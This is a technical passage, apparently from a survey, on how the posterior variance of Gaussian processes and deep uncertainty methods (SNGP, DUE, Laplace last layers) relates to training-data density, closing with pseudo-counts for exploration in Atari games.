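A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose that f is a bump of height 1 and width h centred on x. Its average square over the data is about p(x)h^d. Its s-th derivatives are of size h^(−s), so its squared norm is about h^(d − 2s). The total cost is lowest when the two parts balance, which happens at a width of about (λ/p(x))^(1/(2s)). At that width C(x) is about p(x)h^d, and the posterior variance is about

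σ² / (N p(x) h^d).

This is the noise variance divided by the number of observations within the bump. It has the same form as the approximation that Williams and colleagues found for regression with local basis functions, with h^d as the size of the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood shrinks as the density rises, because with more data the model can resolve finer detail. A hundredfold increase in density therefore puts fewer than a hundred times as many observations into the neighbourhood. For two input dimensions:

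| Model, d = 2 | Exponent | Fall in variance when density rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace kernel, exp(−r/ℓ), s = 1.5 | 0.33 | 4.6-fold |
| Sobolev kernel, s = 2 | 0.5 | 10-fold |
| Sobolev kernel, s = 10 | 0.9 | 63-fold |
| Separate cells with plentiful data | 1 | 100-fold |

In this limit, higher density means lower posterior variance for every such kernel, because the exponent is always positive. The rate at which the variance falls approaches the rate a plain count would give only as s grows large compared with d. A tenfold increase in N has the same effect as a tenfold increase in density, since only the product N p(x) enters the formula. Someone who knows s could correct the rate by raising N × density to the right power.

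The correction is larger in high dimensions. To keep the exponent at 0.9, s has to be five times the dimension, or 320 for 64 features. Users more often choose a Matérn kernel by ν = s − d/2, with typical values such as 5/2. In terms of ν, the exponent is 2ν/(2ν + d). With ν = 5/2, it is 0.83 in one dimension but only 0.07 in 64 dimensions. A hundredfold increase in density in 64 dimensions would therefore reduce the variance by a factor of only 1.4.

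Pauwels and colleagues checked the formula numerically for Matérn kernels, using a grid of 2,000 points weighted by a known one-dimensional density. For small λ, inverting the formula closely recovered the density. They also tried a density on a square, where the level sets of C(x) captured both the round contours in the middle and the square outline.

### The equivalent kernel

Older work derives the same rates differently and also gives values at finite densities. The posterior mean at x is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes. In 1984 Silverman studied these weights for smoothing splines, a relative of Gaussian-process regression, and showed that with many observations they approach a fixed curve, which he called the equivalent kernel. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, derive this curve for any kernel that depends only on the difference between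 two inputs, treating the observations as evenly spread, with ρ per unit of volume.

This simplifies the problem because each frequency of the function can then be estimated separately. Let S(ω) be the kernel's power spectrum, which gives the prior variance at frequency ω. The posterior variance is

v = ∫ 1 / (1/S(ω) + ρ/σ²) dω.

In *Using the Equivalent Kernel to Understand Gaussian Process Regression*, Sollich and Williams derive this integral as the average squared error of a model whose kernel and noise variance are correct. For such a model, this error equals the posterior variance.

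The integrand has the same form as the formula for separate cells, with S(ω) as the prior variance and ρ as the number of observations. At low frequencies, where S(ω) is large, the data dominate and the contribution is about σ²/ρ, as it would be for a plain count. At high frequencies, the contribution stays close to the prior variance S(ω). As ρ increases, the boundary between the two ranges moves to higher frequencies, so the model has more frequencies to estimate. A rough kernel has a lot of prior variance at high frequencies, so the boundary moves quickly and much of the extra data goes into estimating new detail.

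Rasmussen and Williams analyze the kernel exp(−r/ℓ) in one dimension, for which s = 1. Their result implies that v = 1/√(1 + 2m/σ²), where m is the number of observations per lengthscale and σ² is the noise variance, which is 4 in the table.

| Observations per lengthscale | Posterior variance | Equivalent count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.408 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 0.140 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 86 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 279 |

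Each hundredfold increase in density divides the variance by about nine or ten, consistent with the exponent of 0.5. With 10,000 observations per lengthscale, the posterior variance at x is the same as it would be after 279 observations at x itself. A pseudo-count of 10,000 at x would therefore overstate the evidence by a factor of 36.

### Squared-exponential kernels

Pauwels and colleagues conjecture that their theorem fails for the squared-exponential kernel, and in their simulations a jump in the density affected C(x) well beyond the jump. The theorem therefore does not settle whether this kernel behaves almost like a plain count, as one would expect because it is smoother than any Sobolev kernel.

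The equivalent kernel does give an answer for densities that vary slowly. Sollich and Williams find that the average variance falls as (log ρ)^(d/2)/ρ, which is a plain count apart from the logarithm. In two dimensions the integral has a simple exact form. Let t = 2πρℓ²/σ². Then, for a prior variance of 1,

v = log(1 + t)/t.

Raising t from 100 to 10,000 reduces the variance 50-fold, and raising it from 10,000 to a million reduces it 67-fold. With further hundredfold increases in t, the reduction factor slowly approaches 100.

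The density has to change little across the width of the equivalent kernel. More data makes this condition easier to satisfy for a Sobolev kernel, because the width shrinks as a power of ρ. For the squared-exponential kernel, the width shrinks only as 1/√(log ρ). Increasing t from 100 to 1,000,000 reduces the width by about 42 per cent for the squared-exponential kernel and by 90 per cent for a Sobolev kernel with s = 2.

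Sollich and Williams also consider the case where the model uses a squared-exponential kernel but the true function is rougher. In one dimension, for functions drawn with the kernel exp(−r/ℓ), they predict that the actual squared error falls only as 1/√(log ρ). Their simulations, averaged over 100 repetitions, matched this prediction at large ρ. At that rate, raising ρ from 100 to 10,000 would reduce the error by a factor of about 1.4 but the posterior variance by a factor of about 70. The posterior variance still agrees well with a count of the data in this case, but both greatly overstate how much the model has learned.

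### From the population to a finite dataset

The theorem of Pauwels and colleagues concerns the population density as λ goes to 0. A real model has N training inputs and λ = σ²/N, so λ shrinks at the same time as the sample becomes more representative of the population, and the theorem can't be applied directly. If λ is too small for the sample size, the functions being minimized over can drop to zero at each training input and rise in between, and C(x) then reflects the individual points rather than the density. Pauwels and colleagues show an example of this.

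Their bound on the error from using a sample is proportional to 1/(λ²√N), and they describe it as loose. It is useful only if λ²√N is large, but with λ = σ²/N that quantity is σ⁴/N^1.5, which goes to zero as N grows. In terms of posterior variance, the bound allows an error that grows like √N, although the variance can never exceed its prior value.

Chen and Yang (2021), in *Fast Statistical Leverage Score Approximation in Kernel Ridge Regression*, prove a sharper result for Matérn kernels. Their aim is to compute leverage scores quickly, and their approximation is the frequency integral above with ρ replaced by N p(x). At a training input in the interior of the data, they bound the relative error by a constant times

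τ h^(−d) + h, with h = λ^(1/(2s)).

Here τ is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the sample and the population. For a random sample, it is of order 1/√N, up to a logarithmic factor. With λ = σ²/N, the bound goes to zero if s is greater than d. A further assumption, that τ is at most of order h², requires s to be greater than 2. The result therefore covers s = 10 in two dimensions but not s = 2. Even for s = 10, the guarantee improves very slowly, because h falls as N^(−1/20), so a dataset a million times larger only halves h.

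For s = 2 in two dimensions, the case for the formula is less direct. The neighbourhood of width h still contains a growing number of observations, about √N, so treating the data as evenly spread should become more accurate as N grows. Kanagawa and colleagues also report that, when the prior has the right smoothness and λ = σ²/N, the posterior mean approaches the true function at the best possible rate. For squared error, that rate has the same exponent as the variance formula, 2ν/(2ν + d). This supports the rate on average over inputs but does not establish it at each input.

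According to *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024), the equivalent kernel becomes exact when the amount of data and the noise variance both go to infinity in a fixed ratio. Each observation then carries very little information, so its exact position hardly matters. This limit differs from collecting more data at a fixed noise level.

Chen and Yang's experiments suggest that the approximation works reasonably well. They computed exact leverage scores on three real datasets of roughly 10,000 to 18,000 points, using a Matérn kernel with ν = 0.5, and compared each point's share of the total with the share predicted from an estimated density.

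| Dataset | Ratio of predicted to true share, middle 90% of points | Same ratio if all points are treated alike |
|---|---|---|
| RadiusQueriesCount | 0.87 to 1.13 | 0.64 to 1.40 |
| HTRU2 | 0.77 to 1.26 | 0.53 to 1.63 |
| CCPP | 0.79 to 1.21 | 0.72 to 1.33 |

The leverage score is the posterior variance divided by the noise variance, so density predicted relative variance to within about a quarter for most points. However, the scores did not vary much to begin with (last column), and on CCPP the density removed only about a third of the spread. The comparison uses shares of the total, so it does not test agreement in scale. The predictions also came from the full integral for a known kernel rather than from the raw density.

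There is also a simple guarantee in one direction that needs no limit at all. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) bounds the posterior variance through the density of training data near x, relying on the fact that extra observations never raise it. The simplest bound of this kind ignores everything except m observations close to x and uses only their average. If each has prior correlation of at least a with the value at x, and the prior variance is 1, then

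v(x) ≤ 1 − a²/(1 + σ²/m).

With the squared-exponential kernel and a noise variance of 0.25, a hundred observations within a tenth of a lengthscale guarantee a posterior variance of at most 0.012. The bound shows that variance is low where there is plenty of nearby data, but not that it is high where data is sparse.

### Beyond the edge of the data

Where the density is zero, more data from the same source may never resolve the uncertainty. Pauwels and colleagues show that, for Sobolev kernels, C(x) at a point outside the support of p is at most a constant times λ, so the posterior variance λ/C(x) stays above a positive constant however large N becomes.

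This is because a Sobolev kernel allows a function that is 1 at x and exactly zero wherever data occur. The training inputs add no penalty for that function, so C(x) is at most λ times its squared norm. This argument applies directly to a finite sample with λ = σ²/N, so the difficulty in the previous part doesn't arise.

For the kernel exp(−r/ℓ) in one dimension, the variance at a distance r beyond the edge of the data is 1 − exp(−2r/ℓ), even if the function is known perfectly up to that edge. This is 0.18 at a tenth of a lengthscale and 0.86 at a full lengthscale. The true density of the data is zero at both points, so it can't be used to rank them by variance. A fitted density, such as a Gaussian, differs between the two points, but the difference comes from the assumed shape of its tails.

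The squared-exponential kernel is again an exception. Functions drawn from it are so smooth that their values on any interval determine them everywhere, so with unlimited data the variance goes to zero outside the support too. The general bound of Pauwels and colleagues implies that the variance falls no faster than about 1/√N outside the support, compared with almost 1/N inside it.

Neither theorem covers the edge itself. With the kernel exp(−r/ℓ) and plentiful data spread evenly over an interval, the density is the same at the end of the interval as in the middle, but the variance is about twice as large at the end because observations lie on only one side.

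### What the density leaves out

Even where the theorem applies, the density is only one of the quantities that set the variance. The lengthscale is another. For a Matérn kernel with prior variance 1, the constant q₀ depends on ℓ in such a way that

v(x) ≈ q₁ × (σ²/(N p(x) ℓ^d))^(1 − d/(2s)),

where q₁ depends only on s and d. The product N p(x) ℓ^d is the expected number of observations in a box with sides of one lengthscale. The lengthscale thus supplies the unit of volume that a density lacks. In two dimensions with s = 2, halving the lengthscale doubles the variance at every well-covered input, and the density stays the same.

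The lengthscale can also determine whether a gap in the data matters. Consider again two clusters of inputs at −5 and +5, and suppose the function's values at those two points were known exactly. With a squared-exponential kernel of lengthscale 1, the variance midway between them would be almost exactly the prior variance of 1. With a lengthscale of 10, it would be 0.03.

Smoothness changes the exponent, so its effect on the variance depends on the amount of data. Two models with the same lengthscale but different smoothness can have similar variances on a small dataset and very different ones on a large one, so no single constant can convert density into variance for both models.

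Density and posterior variance can rank inputs differently when the noise variance differs between observations. For this case, *Expressive Mortality Models through Gaussian Process Kernels* (2023) replaces σ²I in the variance formula with a matrix of the separate noise variances. If the noise varies slowly across inputs, σ²(x)/(N p(x)) replaces σ²/(N p(x)), so the relevant quantity is density divided by local noise variance. In two dimensions with s = 2, a region with ten times the density of another but a hundred times the noise variance has about three times the posterior variance.

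## Deep kernels and Gaussian-process output layers

Distance between raw images or sentences is a poor measure of their similarity, so practitioners usually compute the kernel on a network's feature vectors. The variance formula of the previous section still applies, with z in place of x, but it requires a matrix with a row for every training input, which is too large for most datasets. The methods below differ mainly in how they avoid that matrix, and each approach changes how closely the variance follows the feature density.

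### Deep kernel learning

Deep kernel learning evaluates an ordinary kernel, often the squared-exponential, at the network's outputs. The network's weights then become settings of the kernel, like the lengthscale. As Ober and colleagues describe, training adjusts all these settings together to maximize the log marginal likelihood, which is the log probability of the observed outcomes under the model:

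log p(y) = −½ log|K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y + constant.

The term with y measures how well the kernel explains the outcomes. The log determinant penalizes kernels flexible enough to explain almost any outcomes.

Each training step factorizes the N × N matrix, which takes time that grows as N³. The finished model consists of the network, the N training feature vectors and the factorized matrix, which has 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 images. The variance at a new input depends on the distances from its feature vector to the training feature vectors, and on the distances between the training feature vectors.

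*Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists other ways to train a deep kernel, such as pretraining the network and then freezing it. If the network is frozen, the previous section's link between density and posterior variance applies, with the feature density as p and the number of features as the dimension. Joint training complicates this because it can pull the features of unrelated inputs together, as a later section discusses.

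### The last layer as a Bayesian linear model

The neural linear model is the Bayesian linear regression described earlier, applied to the features of a trained network. We train the network normally, then run the training data through it again to compute the covariance of the output weights. We only need to store this extra covariance matrix, which has 262,144 entries for 512 features, regardless of the size of the dataset.

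This model's variance keeps the Gaussian-energy form, so it ranks inputs in the same order as a single Gaussian fitted to the features. Like that Gaussian, it cannot detect a gap between two clusters in feature space.

For a classifier, the last-layer Laplace approximation applies the Gaussian approximation already described for logistic regression to the network's output weights. The Gaussian's precision (inverse covariance) is the curvature of the training loss at the trained weights plus the prior's contribution. Gillis and Trappenberg point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) that this works on any trained network without retraining, but leaves out uncertainty about the features. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues argue in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) that this omission does little harm.

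A classifier has a weight vector for each class, so with 512 features and 1,000 classes the full covariance of the weights would have about 260 billion entries. *Efficient Bayesian Updates for Deep Active Learning via Laplace Approximations* (2022) instead uses one 512 × 512 matrix for all classes, chosen as an upper bound on the covariance. It also describes a simpler option that computes the covariance as if the labels were regression outcomes with Gaussian noise, which gives every training point the same weight, as a density does.

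### Confident classifications hardly count

In logistic regression, a training point with predicted probability p adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the precision, whereas in linear regression it adds zzᵀ/σ². The logistic regression point therefore acts like an observation of the logit (the weighted sum before conversion to a probability) with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and 1,001 at p = 0.999.

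The table shows what 1,000 training points contribute if they all share one feature, equal to 1, whose weight has a prior variance of 1.

| Predicted probability of each point | Precision added by 1,000 points | Posterior variance of the logit | Points at p = 0.5 that add as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 0.004 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.011 | 360 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.092 | 40 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |

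The feature density gives a count of 1,000 points in every row. When noise varies between regions, the relevant quantity is density divided by noise variance (see the previous section). For a classifier, this becomes density times p(1 − p).

The probabilities also change as data accumulate. Suppose all 1,000 points belong to one class. The best-fitting logit is then 5.2, a probability of 0.995, and the posterior variance is 0.16. With 100,000 such points, the logit rises to 9.3 and the variance falls only to 0.097. A hundredfold increase in data reduces the variance by a factor of 1.7, whereas in regression the factor would be close to 100. When all the labels agree, more points with the same label show that the logit is large but provide little information about how large it is. So even for separate cells, where density and regression variance agree exactly, logit variance can fall at a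 different rate from the one density predicts.

A high logit variance need not mean an uncertain probability. The standard deviation of the probability is roughly p(1 − p) times that of the logit. The unanimous 1,000 points have a logit variance about 40 times larger than that of 1,000 points split evenly between the classes, but a probability variance about 57 times smaller. The smaller probability variance matches the direction of the Dirichlet example in the first section. A system that requests help when the logit variance is high would do so for the unanimous cell first, even though its label is more predictable and both cells have the same density.

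### Random features: SNGP

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. It approximates a deep kernel of the squared-exponential type by a linear model on random features. These come from multiplying the network's feature vector z by a random matrix W, adding random phases b and taking cosines:

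φ(x) = √(2/D) cos(Wz + b).

The entries of W are drawn from a standard normal distribution, those of b are drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π, and both stay fixed during training. The inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) averages over D random frequencies and approaches exp(−r²/2) as D grows, where r is the distance between the two feature vectors.

Training fits the network and the output weights by gradient descent on the usual classification loss. Spectral normalization, which limits how far each hidden layer can stretch distances, is meant to keep distances between features meaningful. In the final pass through the data, the algorithm builds one matrix per class, starting from the identity matrix and adding p(1 − p)φφᵀ for each training point. It then inverts each matrix to get a covariance matrix Σ, and the variance at a new input is φᵀΣφ. With the usual D = 1,024, each matrix has about a million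 entries. A prediction takes a single pass through the network.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, account for the variance v in a class probability by dividing the logit by √(1 + πv/8). A logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 if v = 0 and 0.86 if v = 10. Because the formula adds a multiple of v to 1, v must have the right scale as well as rank inputs correctly. They therefore tune the kernel's amplitude, which is its prior variance, on held-out data. But with the other settings fixed, the amplitude mainly affects the variance of inputs with little data. In the formula for separate cells, doubling the prior variance doubles the posterior variance of an empty cell and barely changes that of a full one, so tuning the amplitude can't correct the scale everywhere.

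The more serious limitation is that D random features have only D independent directions for the data to determine. For regression with a prior variance of 1, the exact variance far from the data is 1. With random features, its average over a large region far from the data is

1 − (sum of the training points' leverage scores)/D.

This follows because inputs far from the data give vectors φ that are, on average, spread evenly over all D directions, and the sum of the leverage scores measures how many of those directions the data have determined. If the sum is 256 and D = 1,024, the variance far from the data averages 1 − 256/1,024 = 0.75.

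In an extreme case, the variance computed from random features stops distinguishing familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. If 50,000 training inputs have features many lengthscales apart and the noise variance is 1, the exact posterior variance is 0.5 at each training input and 1 far from all of them. With 1,024 random features, it is about 0.02 in both places, because the data have determined nearly every direction. A density estimate with narrow bumps would still separate the two kinds of input. Real features form clusters, so they determine fewer directions, but D, the number of random features, still has to be large compared with the variety of the data.

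Cosines also do not decay with distance, so the approximate kernel leaves small correlations between distant inputs. Liu and colleagues compared the random-feature model with an exact Gaussian process on a one-dimensional regression problem with two clusters of inputs. The approximation reproduced the rise in variance away from the data but added periodic ripples.

Two variants also called SNGP have a different relation to density. The 2020 paper gives an update that replaces the sum over the dataset with a moving average over batches. Once the starting matrix's contribution is negligible, the precision settles at about the sum over one batch. With batches of 128, the variance is roughly what 128 observations would give, whether the dataset has ten thousand inputs or a million. Like a normalized density, the variance doesn't fall as data accumulate. The 2022 paper sums contributions over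 the whole final pass and suggests the moving average for endless streams of data.

The other variant drops the factor p(1 − p). *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025), a comparison of several methods, writes the SNGP variance with the unweighted sum of φφᵀ. For the 1,000 points at p = 0.999 in the table above, this gives a variance of 0.001 instead of 0.50. The unweighted version tracks feature density more closely, but it is the posterior variance of a regression model, not of the classifier.

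### Inducing points: DUE

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) introduced *deterministic uncertainty estimation* (DUE), a deep kernel with constraints on the feature map. DUE keeps the exact kernel and replaces the training data with a summary made up of M inducing points and a Gaussian distribution over the function values at those points, with mean m and covariance S. The inducing points are locations in feature space that need not coincide with any training input.

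Ober and colleagues give the training objective for models of this type, which is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. It equals the expected log probability of the labels under the approximate posterior, minus a penalty for how far the distribution at the inducing points departs from the prior. The first term is a sum over training points, so training can use small batches, and it adjusts the network, the kernel, the inducing locations, m and S together.

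Afterwards the training data are no longer needed. Let c be the list of kernel values between x and the inducing points, and let K_M be the matrix of kernel values among those points. The variance is

v(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀK_M⁻¹c + cᵀK_M⁻¹SK_M⁻¹c.

The first two terms give the variance that would remain at x if the values at the inducing points were known exactly. The last term adds the uncertainty about those values. A training input therefore affects the variance only through the summary.

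The summary does contain something like a density. With one inducing point, Gaussian noise and a prior variance of 1, the best choice of S is

S = 1/(1 + Σ aᵢ²/σ²),

where aᵢ is the prior correlation between the value at training input i and the value at the inducing point. For a squared-exponential kernel, Σ aᵢ² adds up a bump for each training input, so it is an unnormalized kernel density estimate at the inducing point.

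Elsewhere the approximation can err in both directions. In one example, the only training input is one lengthscale from the only inducing point, and the noise variance is 0.25.

| Location | Exact posterior variance | Variance with one inducing point |
|---|---|---|
| At the training input | 0.200 | 0.781 |
| At the inducing point | 0.706 | 0.405 |

The approximate model is too uncertain where it has data and too confident elsewhere. More data at the training input could never bring the variance there below 0.632, as with repeated observations at a single neighbour. Training would avoid this error by moving the inducing point onto the data, but it can't do this for every group of features if there are more groups than inducing points. Ober and colleagues cite a theoretical result that enough inducing points make the bound on the marginal likelihood tight when the noise is Gaussian and the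 inputs are bounded.

### Far from the data

The choice of kernel matters most far from the training features. A radial kernel such as the squared-exponential depends only on distance and falls to zero as distance grows, so the variance far from the data approaches its prior value. For the squared-exponential kernel with prior variance 1 and noise variance σ², if all N training inputs are at least r lengthscales away, the data can reduce the variance by at most N exp(−r²)/σ². With 1,000 inputs and σ² = 1, that is about 0.0001 at four lengthscales. The variance under a linear kernel has no upper limit, because multiplying a feature vector by 10 multiplies its variance by 100.

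The table compares the two for 1,000 observations with noise variance 1 and a single feature that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The linear model has an intercept, and its weights have prior variance 1. The radial kernel has lengthscale 1 and prior variance 1.

| Feature value | Variance, linear kernel | Variance, squared-exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
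| 100 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 1.00 |

At 10 standard deviations the linear model's variance is still fairly low, but further out it keeps rising in step with the negative log density of a Gaussian. The radial kernel's variance rises much sooner but then becomes practically the same for every distant input, so it cannot distinguish a feature value of 10 from one of 1,000. The variance of a random-feature approximation also has a ceiling, though it ripples and may have a lower average. In DUE, the variance returns to the prior value away from the inducing points.

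For a classifier, unbounded variance does not guarantee an uncertain prediction. Moving outward along a ray in feature space multiplies a linear layer's logit and its standard deviation by the same factor. The formula for the predicted probability divides the logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit's variance, so the two increases cancel in the limit and the probability levels off. Starting from a logit of 4 and a variance of 4, the probability of the favoured class rises from 0.92 to a limit of 0.96. This is still better than the limit of 1 that the same layer reaches without any variance. It fits the finding of Kristiadi and colleagues, which Gillis and Trappenberg report, that even a minimal Bayesian treatment of the last layer reduces overconfidence. With a radial kernel and a prior mean of zero, moving outward instead returns the logit to zero and the probability to 0.5.

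Liu and colleagues designed SNGP with this last behaviour in mind. They prove that if labels outside the training domain can be anything, the best prediction there for the worst case gives all classes equal probability. They conclude that a model should be "distance aware". In the 2020 paper, they define this to mean that the model's uncertainty is a monotonic function of the average squared distance to the training data, and they give the squared-exponential Gaussian process as an example.

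The definition uses average distance, so taken literally it fits the linear model better than the Gaussian process. For the earlier example of two clusters at −5 and +5, the average squared distance is 51 at the centre of a cluster and 26 midway between them. Linear regression is most certain midway, as the definition requires, while a Gaussian process with lengthscale 1 is close to its maximum uncertainty there. Distance to the nearest data would describe the intended behaviour better, and it is closer to what a local density measures.

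### Results on unfamiliar images

The original 2020 tests measured how well SNGP networks trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The area under the precision-recall curve, a score whose maximum is 1, was 0.990 for SNGP, 0.964 for an ensemble of ten networks and 0.781 for a plain network. SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per image, and the ensemble took 38.1. In 2021 the DUE paper reported that its method outperformed all other single-pass methods on the same pair of datasets.

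The 2022 paper repeated the SNGP tests with the measure that Park and Blei used, the probability that a method scores an unfamiliar image as less familiar than a familiar one. The "random features only" column is SNGP without spectral normalization.

| Training data and unfamiliar images | Plain network | Random features only | SNGP | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.946 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
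| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.799 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.814 |

The Gaussian-process layer helped most when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, which look very different from the training images. The ensemble did better when the unfamiliar images came from the other CIFAR collection. The 2022 tests scored each image by its highest class probability, which depends on both the logits and the variance, so the table doesn't show how well the variance would do alone. It also doesn't compare the variance with a feature density.

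In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still count SNGP among the strongest single-model methods. But they warn that methods relying on one set of features miss the uncertainty that arises because different networks can fit the data equally well. They also cite evidence that the reliability of such methods depends on architecture and training choices.

One such choice, the scale of the entries of W, can greatly change how strongly the kernel correlates two images. *probly* (2026), a recent re-implementation, draws these entries with a standard deviation of 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet, which makes the kernel's lengthscale 20 times longer for ImageNet. Two images whose feature vectors lie 10 units apart have essentially no prior correlation at 1.0, but a correlation of 0.88 at 0.05, where each counts as strong evidence about the other. A density fitted to the same features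 would be identical under both settings.

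## Turning a density into a number of observations

Some applications need an actual number of observations. An agent's reward for visiting a state may shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of earlier visits, and a Dirichlet prior takes its evidence in whole or fractional counts. Since a density is an amount per unit of volume, the conversion is

count = N × density × volume,

and someone has to choose the volume.

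### The missing volume

Suppose 10,000 training inputs have ten features each, and the density at x is 0.005. With a volume of 1, the count at x is 50. Doubling every feature and halving the last layer's weights, the change of units from the first section, leaves the network's predictions the same but divides the density by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the volume stays at 1, the count falls to 0.05. The volume should have grown by the same factor, but we can't tell that from the density.

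One solution is to divide feature space into cells and count the observations in each. *CDE* (2025), a method for training language models by reinforcement learning, sorts responses into 2ᵏ cells according to which side of each of k random planes through the origin their feature vectors fall on. Doubling every feature's value leaves each vector in the same cell, so the counts don't change. But the counts depend on k, which the researcher has to choose. With 10,000 responses, the average cell holds 625 of them if k = 4 and about 0.15 if k = 16.

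In a Gaussian process, the kernel's lengthscale sets the volume. Posterior networks, covered in the next section, set it through a fixed total called the certainty budget.

### Rankings depend on the coordinates

Doubling every feature divides all densities by the same number, so it does not affect which inputs look least familiar. A nonlinear change of coordinates can affect this, because it divides the density at each point by the factor by which it stretches volume there, which varies from place to place. For example, a standard Gaussian in three dimensions is densest at its centre. In terms of the radius r and two angles, its density gains a factor proportional to r², so it is zero at the centre and peaks, along any direction, at a radius of √2.

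Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any strictly positive density on a convex region and any continuous score that stays above some positive constant, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density at every point equal the score. A suitable choice of coordinates can therefore produce any ranking. Even when the overall distribution is held fixed, a change of coordinates in two or more dimensions can swap the densities of two chosen points. A network trained to make its features follow a standard Gaussian could thus still rank individual inputs arbitrarily.

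Le Lan and Dinh contrast this with classification. A perfect classifier gives an object the same label in either coordinate system, because its decision rule can be carried over from one to the other. They argue that a detector of unusual inputs should meet the same standard, at least with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. A detector based on density fails this standard even when the density model is perfect.

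Training only partly restricts the choice of feature coordinates. If the last layer is linear, a nonlinear change to a feature that it uses would alter the predictions. But with 512 features and ten classes, that layer uses at most ten directions of feature space. Le Lan and Dinh's construction changes only one coordinate, so applying it to one of the other 502 directions could produce any density ranking without changing any prediction.

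Changing coordinates does not affect posterior variance if the prior over functions changes with them. The Gaussian-process formula uses the inputs only through kernel values, so the variance stays the same if the kernel assigns each pair of inputs the same covariance as before. But if a user doubles the features and keeps the kernel's formula and lengthscale, an observation that was half a lengthscale away is now a full lengthscale away. In the earlier example with one observation, this raises the variance at x from 0.377 to 0.706.

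Posterior variance also depends on a choice, but a Bayesian has to state that choice as a prior. A density depends on the choice of a volume measure, which users usually take from whatever coordinates the features have. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the ratio of two densities at the same point doesn't depend on the coordinates, because changing them divides both densities by the same factor.

### Counting by the change in density

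Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derive a count from two such densities: the model's probability for x before and after it trains on x once more. Call these ρ and ρ′. If the model were simply recording frequencies, with N occurrences of x among n observations, they would be

ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1).

There are two equations and two unknowns. Substituting n = N/ρ into the second equation gives

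N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

The calculation gives both the pseudo-count N and the total n, which need not equal the number of training inputs. For a model that records frequencies, N is the true count. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that N is the true count plus one for a model that starts every category with a count of one. The pseudo-count therefore includes the prior's contribution, which the equivalent count subtracts.

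The formula gives a different count from N × density when a model generalizes. Suppose a model gives the same probability to 100 states it cannot tell apart. After 10,000 observations, 50 of them in this group, each state has probability 0.00005, and multiplying by 10,000 gives a count of 0.5. One more observation of any state in the group raises each state's probability by about 2 per cent, as it would for a single state seen 50 times. The pseudo-count is therefore about 50, because it includes observations of every state the model treats as the same. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* compared the two counts on a density over features and found that the pseudo-count was usually larger and led to better performance.

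For the pseudo-count to grow at the same rate as the true count, the model must learn at the right speed as well as have an accurate density. When x occurs again after n observations, its frequency moves 1/(n + 1) of the way towards 1. If a model instead moves a constant fraction α of the way, the formula gives a pseudo-count of ρ(1 − α)/α. With α = 0.01, this can never exceed 99, however large the dataset. Bellemare and colleagues discuss a model whose step shrinks as n^(−2/3). Its probabilities converge to the true frequencies, but after a million observations a state with frequency 0.1 has a pseudo-count of only about 1,000 instead of 100,000.

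Their main theoretical result connects the pseudo-count to Bayesian learning. For a Bayesian mixture of density models, they define the information gain as the change in the posterior over those models when x occurs. If no model in the mixture ever lowers its probability for x after seeing x, then

information gain ≤ log(ρ′/ρ) ≤ 1/N.

A high pseudo-count thus guarantees that one more occurrence of x would change the mixture little. But the mixture only models where inputs fall, so a high pseudo-count implies knowledge of the outcome at x only if the outcome varies across inputs on the same scale over which the density model generalizes.

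### Exploration in Atari games

Bellemare and colleagues first checked the pseudo-counts on Freeway, a video game in which a chicken crosses a road. Their agent alternated between waiting and walking for 250,000 frames at a time. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at first, grew roughly in line with the true count, and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. Both pseudo-counts were a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between them also differed from the true ratio.

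They then gave game-playing agents an extra reward of 0.05/√(N + 0.01) for each state. Apart from the small constant, this has the same form as the posterior standard deviation in a well-filled cell, σ/√m. The best-known result was on Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that most earlier agents scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus consistently passed through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. In a test on 60 games with a different learning algorithm, the bonus reduced the number of games in which the agent did little or no better than random play from 15 to 10.

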